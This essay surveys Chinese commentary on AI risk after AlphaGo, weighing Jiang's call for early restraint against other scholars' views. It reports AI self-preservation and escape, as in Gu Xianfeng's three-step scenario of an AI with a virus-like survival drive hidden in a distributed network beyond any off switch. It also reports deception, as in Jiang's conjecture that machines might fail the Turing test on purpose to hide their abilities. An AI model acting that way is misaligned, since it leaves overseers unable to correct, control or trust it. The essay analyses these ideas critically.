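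An example Lin had used a little earlier supports Liu. Lin admitted that brain scientists kill animals in their experiments and that this was evil by Jiang's standard, but said the knowledge could save patients. The researchers do this harm themselves, and Lin defended it by weighing it against the benefit. If researchers have to justify killing animals in this way, it is hard to see why they should not also have to justify the foreseeable results of what they build. And Jiang most feared an AI acting outside anyone's control, in which case there might be no user to blame.

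During the audience discussion, a reporter asked Lin why he expected the good to outweigh the bad. Lin replied that humanity had invented weapons of mass destruction and survived, and that past extinctions had come from changes in the environment, not from any one species. Survival so far is weak evidence, because only survivors can cite it. The claim about extinctions is also wrong, since humans have hunted several species out of existence, and those species are the relevant precedent for people worried about a more capable successor.

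### A limit at consciousness

Wei proposed a compromise in which researchers would stop at consciousness but could go on imitating calculation, reasoning and memory. He suggested that this might need laws like those many governments had used to restrict human cloning.

Cloning is an encouraging precedent because it shows that scientists can refrain from doing something that looks feasible. But a law against human cloning forbids something definite, and a cloned child would be physical evidence that someone had broken it. Consciousness is much harder to define or detect. Wei himself later told the audience that it was one of four great unsolved problems of science, and that analysing a brain into its parts might never explain it. A legislator could hardly define the point at which a laboratory must stop if nobody knows how matter produces consciousness.

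Countries also had less to gain from cloning people than from building better AI. Lin soon said that conscious robots would be a very important research direction and that every country was sure to invest heavily in them. The two natural scientists on the panel therefore disagreed about the only limit either had proposed.

The limit may also be in the wrong place. Yu Hai argued that machines could replace humanity only if they became conscious. If he is right, Wei's rule would be enough. But the danger Hawking described, a capable AI pursuing the wrong goals, does not require the AI to be conscious. A law based on a system's capabilities would cover that case, and inspectors could at least try to measure those capabilities.

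### The bomb and the book

Jiang conceded Lin's main point, that if we don't do it, others will. He compared AI to the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt to warn that Nazi Germany was working on such a weapon, and the letter helped bring about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Late in life Einstein signed a declaration that, in Jiang's account, demanded a ban on nuclear weapons. Jiang took this to mean that Einstein had recognised the work as evil in itself and had done it only because he had no choice.

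Einstein did not work on the Manhattan Project. The declaration he signed in 1955 mainly urged governments to settle their disputes without war, and treated giving up nuclear weapons as useful but insufficient. More importantly for Lin's argument, Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the Americans continued their work after Germany surrendered. Fear of a rival can therefore start an arms race even when the rival is barely competing, and the race can continue after the original reason for it is gone.

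Two scholars at Jiang's university, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), warn against comparing AI to nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Avoiding the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They argue that the comparison hides differences in what the two technologies are and how they affect the world, and that it encourages people to see AI as a new Cold War between two powers and forget everyone else involved. Both criticisms apply to Jiang. A bomb needs rare material and has one main purpose, whereas hospitals, shops and armies can all use the same AI methods. And AlphaGo came from a company, so an agreement between governments would also have to bind firms.

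Jiang then turned to the classification in his book *What should we let science do today?* He described only two of its four types to the forum. One is contested work that there is no need to do, and the other is contested work that "now" has to be done, which is where he put AI. The remaining two may be necessary and unnecessary uncontested work, but that is a guess from his wording.

His example of necessity was military. He said that Americans were keenest on AI for military use, and that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite". The phrase refers to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite, launched in 1970. Jiao Zhengshan and Sun Lie (2025), in *战略必争领域的“非对称”赶超* ("'Asymmetric' catching up in strategic fields"), call it the most important big-science project in the history of the People's Republic and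 conclude from it that China must be able to catch up independently. The slogan fits poorly with Jiang's use of Einstein as an example of regret. Chinese people generally remember their own bomb as a triumph, and a government that adopted the slogan would be unlikely to share the regret.

Jiang holds both that some technologies must be stopped at the source and that China has to develop AI. "Some technologies" need not include AI, but he used the phrase in answer to a remark about AI, so he probably meant to include it. Lin had not talked him out of his position either, because the book already classed AI as unavoidable. On the most charitable reading, the two views are consistent: everyone ought to stop, but China cannot until others do. Many supporters of nuclear disarmament take the same view of their own country's weapons. Because Jiang says "now", AI could move to the other contested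 type if the rivalry eases. His example of necessity, a military threat, would also justify less than his classification does, because it is no reason to automate a solar panel factory.

The Einstein comparison, however, fits badly with Jiang's advice to decide about the tiger while it is small. Einstein first supported the bomb and called for restraint later, when several countries were already building arsenals that they still have. If a dangerous AI could escape control, restraint might come too late. Jiang's view therefore requires the rivals to agree before the technology matures, but he did not propose an agreement at the forum.

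## Where Jiang stood among Chinese commentators

On 22 March 2016, a week after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, the Shanghai newspaper Jiefang Daily published Jiang's article *警惕人工智能的五个"烟雾弹"* ("Beware the five 'smoke bombs' of AI"). In *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016) ("From AlphaGo to parallel intelligence"), Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences cited it and a Wall Street Journal essay by the American computer scientist David Gelernter among the warnings he was answering. Wang did not repeat Jiang's arguments or explain the smoke bombs, so any comparison of Jiang's reasoning with other people's has to use what he said in 2015 and 2017.

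The debate was older than AlphaGo, which gave both sides a real machine to argue about. In February 2015, a translated American essay on superintelligence spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging app. It compared the birth of a super AI to an all-powerful god arriving on Earth, and asked whether the god would be kind. That June, William Wang (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") whether such ideas were science or junk science. Wang complained of hand-drawn charts with no real data behind them.

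### A better tool

On 18 March 2016 China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016) combined a technical explanation by Yang Feng, who taught automation at Northwestern Polytechnical University, with a commentary by Zhang Zhouxiang, a writer at the paper. Yang called AlphaGo a big step forward because it could learn. Zhang thought that fears of AI enslaving people were unnecessary, "at least for the time being". He argued that machines only carry out orders and that nobody can perfectly imitate a brain that scientists don't yet understand. The second argument has the same gap as Chen Zifu's about the worm, since AI does not have to copy the brain.

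Zhang's views were closer to Jiang's than the headline suggests. Both thought AI was still far from human intelligence, and both expected it to take jobs. Zhang mentioned the robots on Foxconn's assembly lines and understood the workers' sense of urgency. But he concluded that this was no reason for China to fall behind in research, whereas Jiang wanted people to decide, while they still had time, whether to continue developing AI.

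Most of the AI specialists who commented also thought human-level machines were a long way off. AlphaGo's first two wins did not surprise Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan. In China Watch · Watch China's *AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*, he recalled that Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov had also caught the world's attention and now looked like just another step. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University distinguished perception, cognition and creativity in *"弱人工智能+"时代来了* (2016) ("The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived"). He thought AI had come close to human performance only in perception, and that researchers were still struggling with cognition.

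Wei Hui gave this view some historical support in his 2017 lecture, which Wenhui Bao printed. Turing had expected a program to pass his test by 2000. Researchers in the 1960s had expected robot secretaries, robot psychologists and a program that could beat chess masters, but only the chess program was built, 30 years late. Japan's plan for a computer that people could talk to also soon failed. This record was a fair reason to discount the next confident forecast but a poor guide to how long the remaining problems would take, and several that Wei listed were solved within a decade.

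Wang Feiyue was the most enthusiastic. He thought AlphaGo mattered because it offered a practical way to handle problems with too many possibilities to check, though he denied that it contained any new AI technique or marked the start of human-level AI. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a very simple abstract computer can carry out every reasonable computation. Wang modelled an "AlphaGo Thesis" on it, proposing that AlphaGo's methods could handle every reasonable complex problem, including those that computer scientists call NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that always finds the exact answer in reasonable time. "Handle" must mean finding good answers rather than perfect ones, because AlphaGo itself lost a game. If the thesis held, the methods AlphaGo used for Go would also work on traffic, markets and companies.

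Wang promised that this would create large numbers of jobs better suited to human nature. He pointed out that computers had done away with typists and typesetters but had created more kinds of work than they destroyed. In another article, which Science and Technology Review summarised that March, he predicted that a new class of "knowledge workers" would follow farmers and industrial workers. But if AlphaGo's methods can handle almost any complex problem, as he also forecast, they can presumably handle many of the new jobs too. Jiang raised this difficulty about the 90 per cent.

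Wang compared the AI threat thesis to the Maya prophecy of the end of the world, which people could refute only by waiting. The comparison fits Jiang's conjecture about machines that fail the Turing test on purpose, but not his worries about jobs, which people can check against employment figures. Wang also asked how anyone could restrict AI without abolishing mathematics, physics and philosophy. This argument is weak because governments restrict chemical weapons without abolishing chemistry.

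Wang was motivated most by history. In the nineteenth century, some Chinese people had resisted cameras for fear that they might steal souls, and railways for fear that they might disturb the ancestors. Wang thought the delay had badly hurt the country, and he wanted China to speed up and use AI in economic and military competition. He also had a personal motive. In 2015 he had helped plan a match in Silicon Valley between people and a Go program, called "Let'sGo", hoping that a Chinese program would be the one to master Go. The plan fell through, and Google's program did so first. In 2017 Lin Longnian expressed to Jiang a fear of falling behind much like Wang's.

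Andrew Ng, whom the journal's survey described as head of Stanford's AI laboratory, dismissed the claim that AI posed a threat as commercial hype. But people who sold AI also had a commercial reason to calm the public. Jiang had no AI product to sell, though by 2017 he had a book to sell.

### The debate on television

On the evening of 24 March 2016, the Boao Forum, an annual meeting of politicians and business people on Hainan island, held a televised debate on robots and AI. Chen Weihong of China Central Television chaired it for almost three hours. According to the forum's official summary, he began with AlphaGo and asked whether machines could really defeat people and become self-aware.

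Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou, had predicted that AlphaGo would win 5–0. He expected computers to win at every board game but doubted that they would always beat people at buying shares. He said a machine has the advantage over a few moments, when the data are limited, but over a day or a month prices depend on the whole economy and on insider trading. He thought machines would never acquire human morality, emotion or attitudes to life and death. Hong Xiaowen of Microsoft told the audience not to worry about computers becoming cleverer than people, because creativity is harder to build than the ability to learn.

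Two panellists expected much more of AI. Yuan Hui, whose company Xiaoi made chatbots, thought that robots would eventually become self-aware and that people were creating a new species. The American researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that machines would soon match the brain's ability to learn new tasks without reprogramming. He said the field's final aim was AI that writes its own programs and programs other robots. Jiang had told Wenhui Bao a year earlier that a program that wrote its own rules for learning would frighten him.

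The summary records no proposal by the panelists to slow or limit research. The speakers disagreed about what machines could become, but most worked for firms building AI, and even those who expected a new species talked about it as an achievement. Ren Quan, an actor turned investor, looked forward to a robot that could perform in his place.

Xinmin Evening News (2017) took a similar tone a year later in *人工智能是伙伴不是隐患* ("AI is a partner, not a hidden danger"), which collected views before the Ke Jie match. Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, said that worrying now about AI overtaking people was a bit like wondering about traffic jams on Mars. Yuan now stressed that outside Go, AlphaGo might be less capable than a child. Despite the headline, the newspaper also expected banks to lay off customer service staff as chatbots took over their work.

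Jiang had not claimed that super AI was about to arrive, which is the claim the Mars joke answers well. A traffic jam also builds up in plain sight and does no permanent damage, so people can wait for one before they act. Zhang's comparison works only if Jiang was wrong about both things he feared, that the warning signs of a dangerous AI might be hidden and that the damage might be irreversible.

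### A new species and a quiet revolution

The most alarmed Chinese reaction to the match came from a computer scientist. Gu Xianfeng, a professor at Stony Brook University in New York who was visiting Tsinghua, wrote "The singularity arrives", the essay that called AlphaGo a new species. He defined the singularity as the moment when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a stronger program. He thought deep learning was close to that point or already past it.

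Gu then took up the usual comfort, that people can always pull the plug. He reasoned in three steps:

1. A system that protects itself from harm has a kind of self, at least as far as an observer can tell. Computer viruses already have a primitive one, because they copy themselves whenever they can.
2. No government can delete Bitcoin, because its records are spread over a worldwide network.
3. Someone could therefore give AlphaGo a virus's drive to survive and hide it in such a network, where it would go on evolving. Only all the world's governments and organisations acting together could remove it.

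The third step fails for AlphaGo, because a Go program with a virus attached is still skilled only at Go. Bitcoin also survives because many people choose to run its software and profit from it. But Gu was right that an off switch is a poor safeguard against software that can copy itself. Jiang had argued along related lines in 2015 that the internet had freed AI from the limits of a single body. They disagreed on timing, since Gu thought the decisive step might already have happened and Jiang put even strong AI decades away. Gu asked what could balance the power of AI the way nuclear arsenals balance one another, but he proposed no limit on research.

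He Wanqing, a council member of the China Computer Federation, gave more cautious support to the view that AI was a threat. Science and Technology Review reported his view that AI threatened people through their own cooperation and failure to act, not by surpassing them in everything. Wei Hui's account of the driverless car, sixteen months later, is a good example of this danger.

Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem* and is China's best-known science fiction writer, also started from driverless cars. In *The Robot Revolution Will Be the Quietest One*, an essay published in the New York Times that December, Liu Cixin (2016) said it was his duty as a science fiction writer to warn people that the revolution had begun. He argued that nobody had noticed because the robots looked like cars. Liu, though Chinese, was following the unwritten rule that Jiang had noticed in Western science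 fiction.

Liu expected people to trust machines once machines drove safely, and then to hand over one kind of work after another without much thought. Eventually, perhaps 10 per cent of people or fewer would have jobs. That could lead to a long conflict between those who controlled AI and everyone else, with the winners protected by walls and armed robots. If governments planned well, most people could instead live comfortably on welfare, but they would still gradually give up their autonomy and become AI's pets, unaware of its plans.

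Liu's bad scenario closely resembles the unemployment and instability that Jiang described in 2017. Liu's good scenario explains how people could lose control without a riot, a war or a malicious machine, which Jiang's account does not. People accept each step because it is convenient, and they end up dependent, but Liu does not claim that they go extinct.

### Jobs without extinction

Kai-Fu Lee considered the singularity, the question that most worried Jiang, interesting but not pressing. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the New York Times in June 2017, two weeks before Jiang's forum, he wrote that it might be hundreds of years away, if it ever came, and that no known path led from AlphaGo to general AI. His estimate now looks less accurate than Jiang's "decades", because within ten years chatbots made great progress in two of the abilities he said general AI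 would need, common-sense reasoning and knowledge of many fields.

Lee was as gloomy as Jiang about jobs, and more specific. He thought that AI, unlike earlier machines, would destroy jobs without replacing them. He expected retraining to help only a little, because creative jobs are hard to learn and society needs a limited number of bartenders. He proposed taxing successful companies heavily to pay a basic income, on condition that people trained for work or did "service jobs of love", such as taking an old person to the doctor. Lee was arguing partly against his own interest, since his firm had invested in a company that could issue millions of loans with almost no staff.

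Lee then asked who would pay in countries without such companies. Good products attract users, users supply data, and data improve the products, so he expected most of the profits to go to China and the United States. Other countries might have to accept welfare payments from one of the two in return for letting its companies in. Jiang also talked about rivalry between states, but he meant weapons, whereas Lee thought poorer countries would lose out even if nobody threatened them.

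Some commentators did want limits on AI. According to a summary by getAbstract, Wang Jilong of Tsinghua wrote an article after Ke Jie's defeat urging people to act before AI replaced them as thinkers. He suggested either restraining AI through regulation or learning to integrate with it. Jiang would have accepted regulation, but at the forum he rejected integration.

### A distant danger and a present decision

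| | Main danger | How near | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Unemployment, then extinction | Strong AI in decades, super AI soon after | Decide early whether to go on; China has to develop AI for now |
| Zhang Zhouxiang, in China Daily | Lost jobs | Already starting | Keep up in research |
| Wang Feiyue | China falling behind | Immediate | Speed up |
| Gu | AI that nobody can switch off | Near or already here | No proposal |
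| Liu Cixin | Unemployment and loss of autonomy | Already starting, but gradual | Plan the transition |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Unemployment and inequality | Soon | Tax and redistribute |

Jiang's fears about jobs were common, and Zhang shared them even in a reassuring article. Gu also feared losing control of AI. Jiang conceded that China could not simply stop, which put him closer to Wang Feiyue than his reputation as a pessimist suggests.

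Jiang was more unusual in arguing that a distant danger called for a decision now. Zhang Zhouxiang, Zhang Yaqin and Kai-Fu Lee all thought super AI was far away and concluded that the question could wait, while Gu was alarmed because he thought it was near. Jiang also thought it was far away, but he wanted to settle the question early because he did not trust people to notice when it was near. Nothing in the articles by Wang, Gu, Liu and Lee resembles his warning that machines might conceal their abilities or his advice against subsidising robots that only cut costs.

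The view that there was time to wait remained popular. In November 2017, a commentary in Sixth Tone (2017), an English-language magazine from Shanghai, described China's middle class as unsure whether AI would free or impoverish it. The commentary advised its members that a machine able to challenge human intelligence was too far off to worry about.

In April 2019, less than two years after Jiang's forum, the legal scholar Feng Xiang raised human extinction again in Wenhui Bao's lecture series. The newspaper reported him as saying that people pass their own values on to the machines they train. Capitalism's first principle is self-interest, he argued, so a machine that learned it would pursue its own interests, which would begin humanity's destruction. Jiang had talked about AI with bad intentions without saying where they would come from. Feng offered an explanation, but a machine could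 learn about self-interest from people without adopting it as a goal.

### Alarm among computer scientists

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed, including Zeng Yi, who worked at the same institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as Wang Feiyue. Zeng told Wenhui Bao that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them while few people talked about prevention. He thought six months would not be enough, but would be better than no preparation at all.

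Like Jiang in 2015, Zeng asked for restraint even though he thought the machines of the day were weak. He called them information-processing tools that seemed intelligent but understood nothing. His immediate reasons, however, were different and did not depend on an AI escaping control. He worried about false information destroying trust, and about people handing responsible decisions to a tool that cannot take responsibility.

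The same issue of the paper quoted Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, on a difficulty with deciding early, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and once it exists, action is often too late or too expensive. The dilemma applies directly to Jiang's tiger. Liang was optimistic that regulators could adjust as they went, as they had with cars, which had brakes before they sold in large numbers and gained airbags much later. Adjusting this way works for a technology whose early accidents are survivable, and Liang himself admitted that AI was moving unusually fast.

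By July 2025 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, shared the concern. Jin (2025) interviewed him at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Yao thought general AI was coming faster than expected and wanted stronger safety governance. He gave a technical reason that Jiang had not: computer scientists can often prove that a traditional algorithm does what they designed it to do, but they have no such guarantee for AI. The Shanghai Consensus, a statement issued during the conference, called on governments and researchers to keep AI systems under human control. Yao did not propose stopping AI at the source. He expected people everywhere to live better if governments managed the safety problem well.
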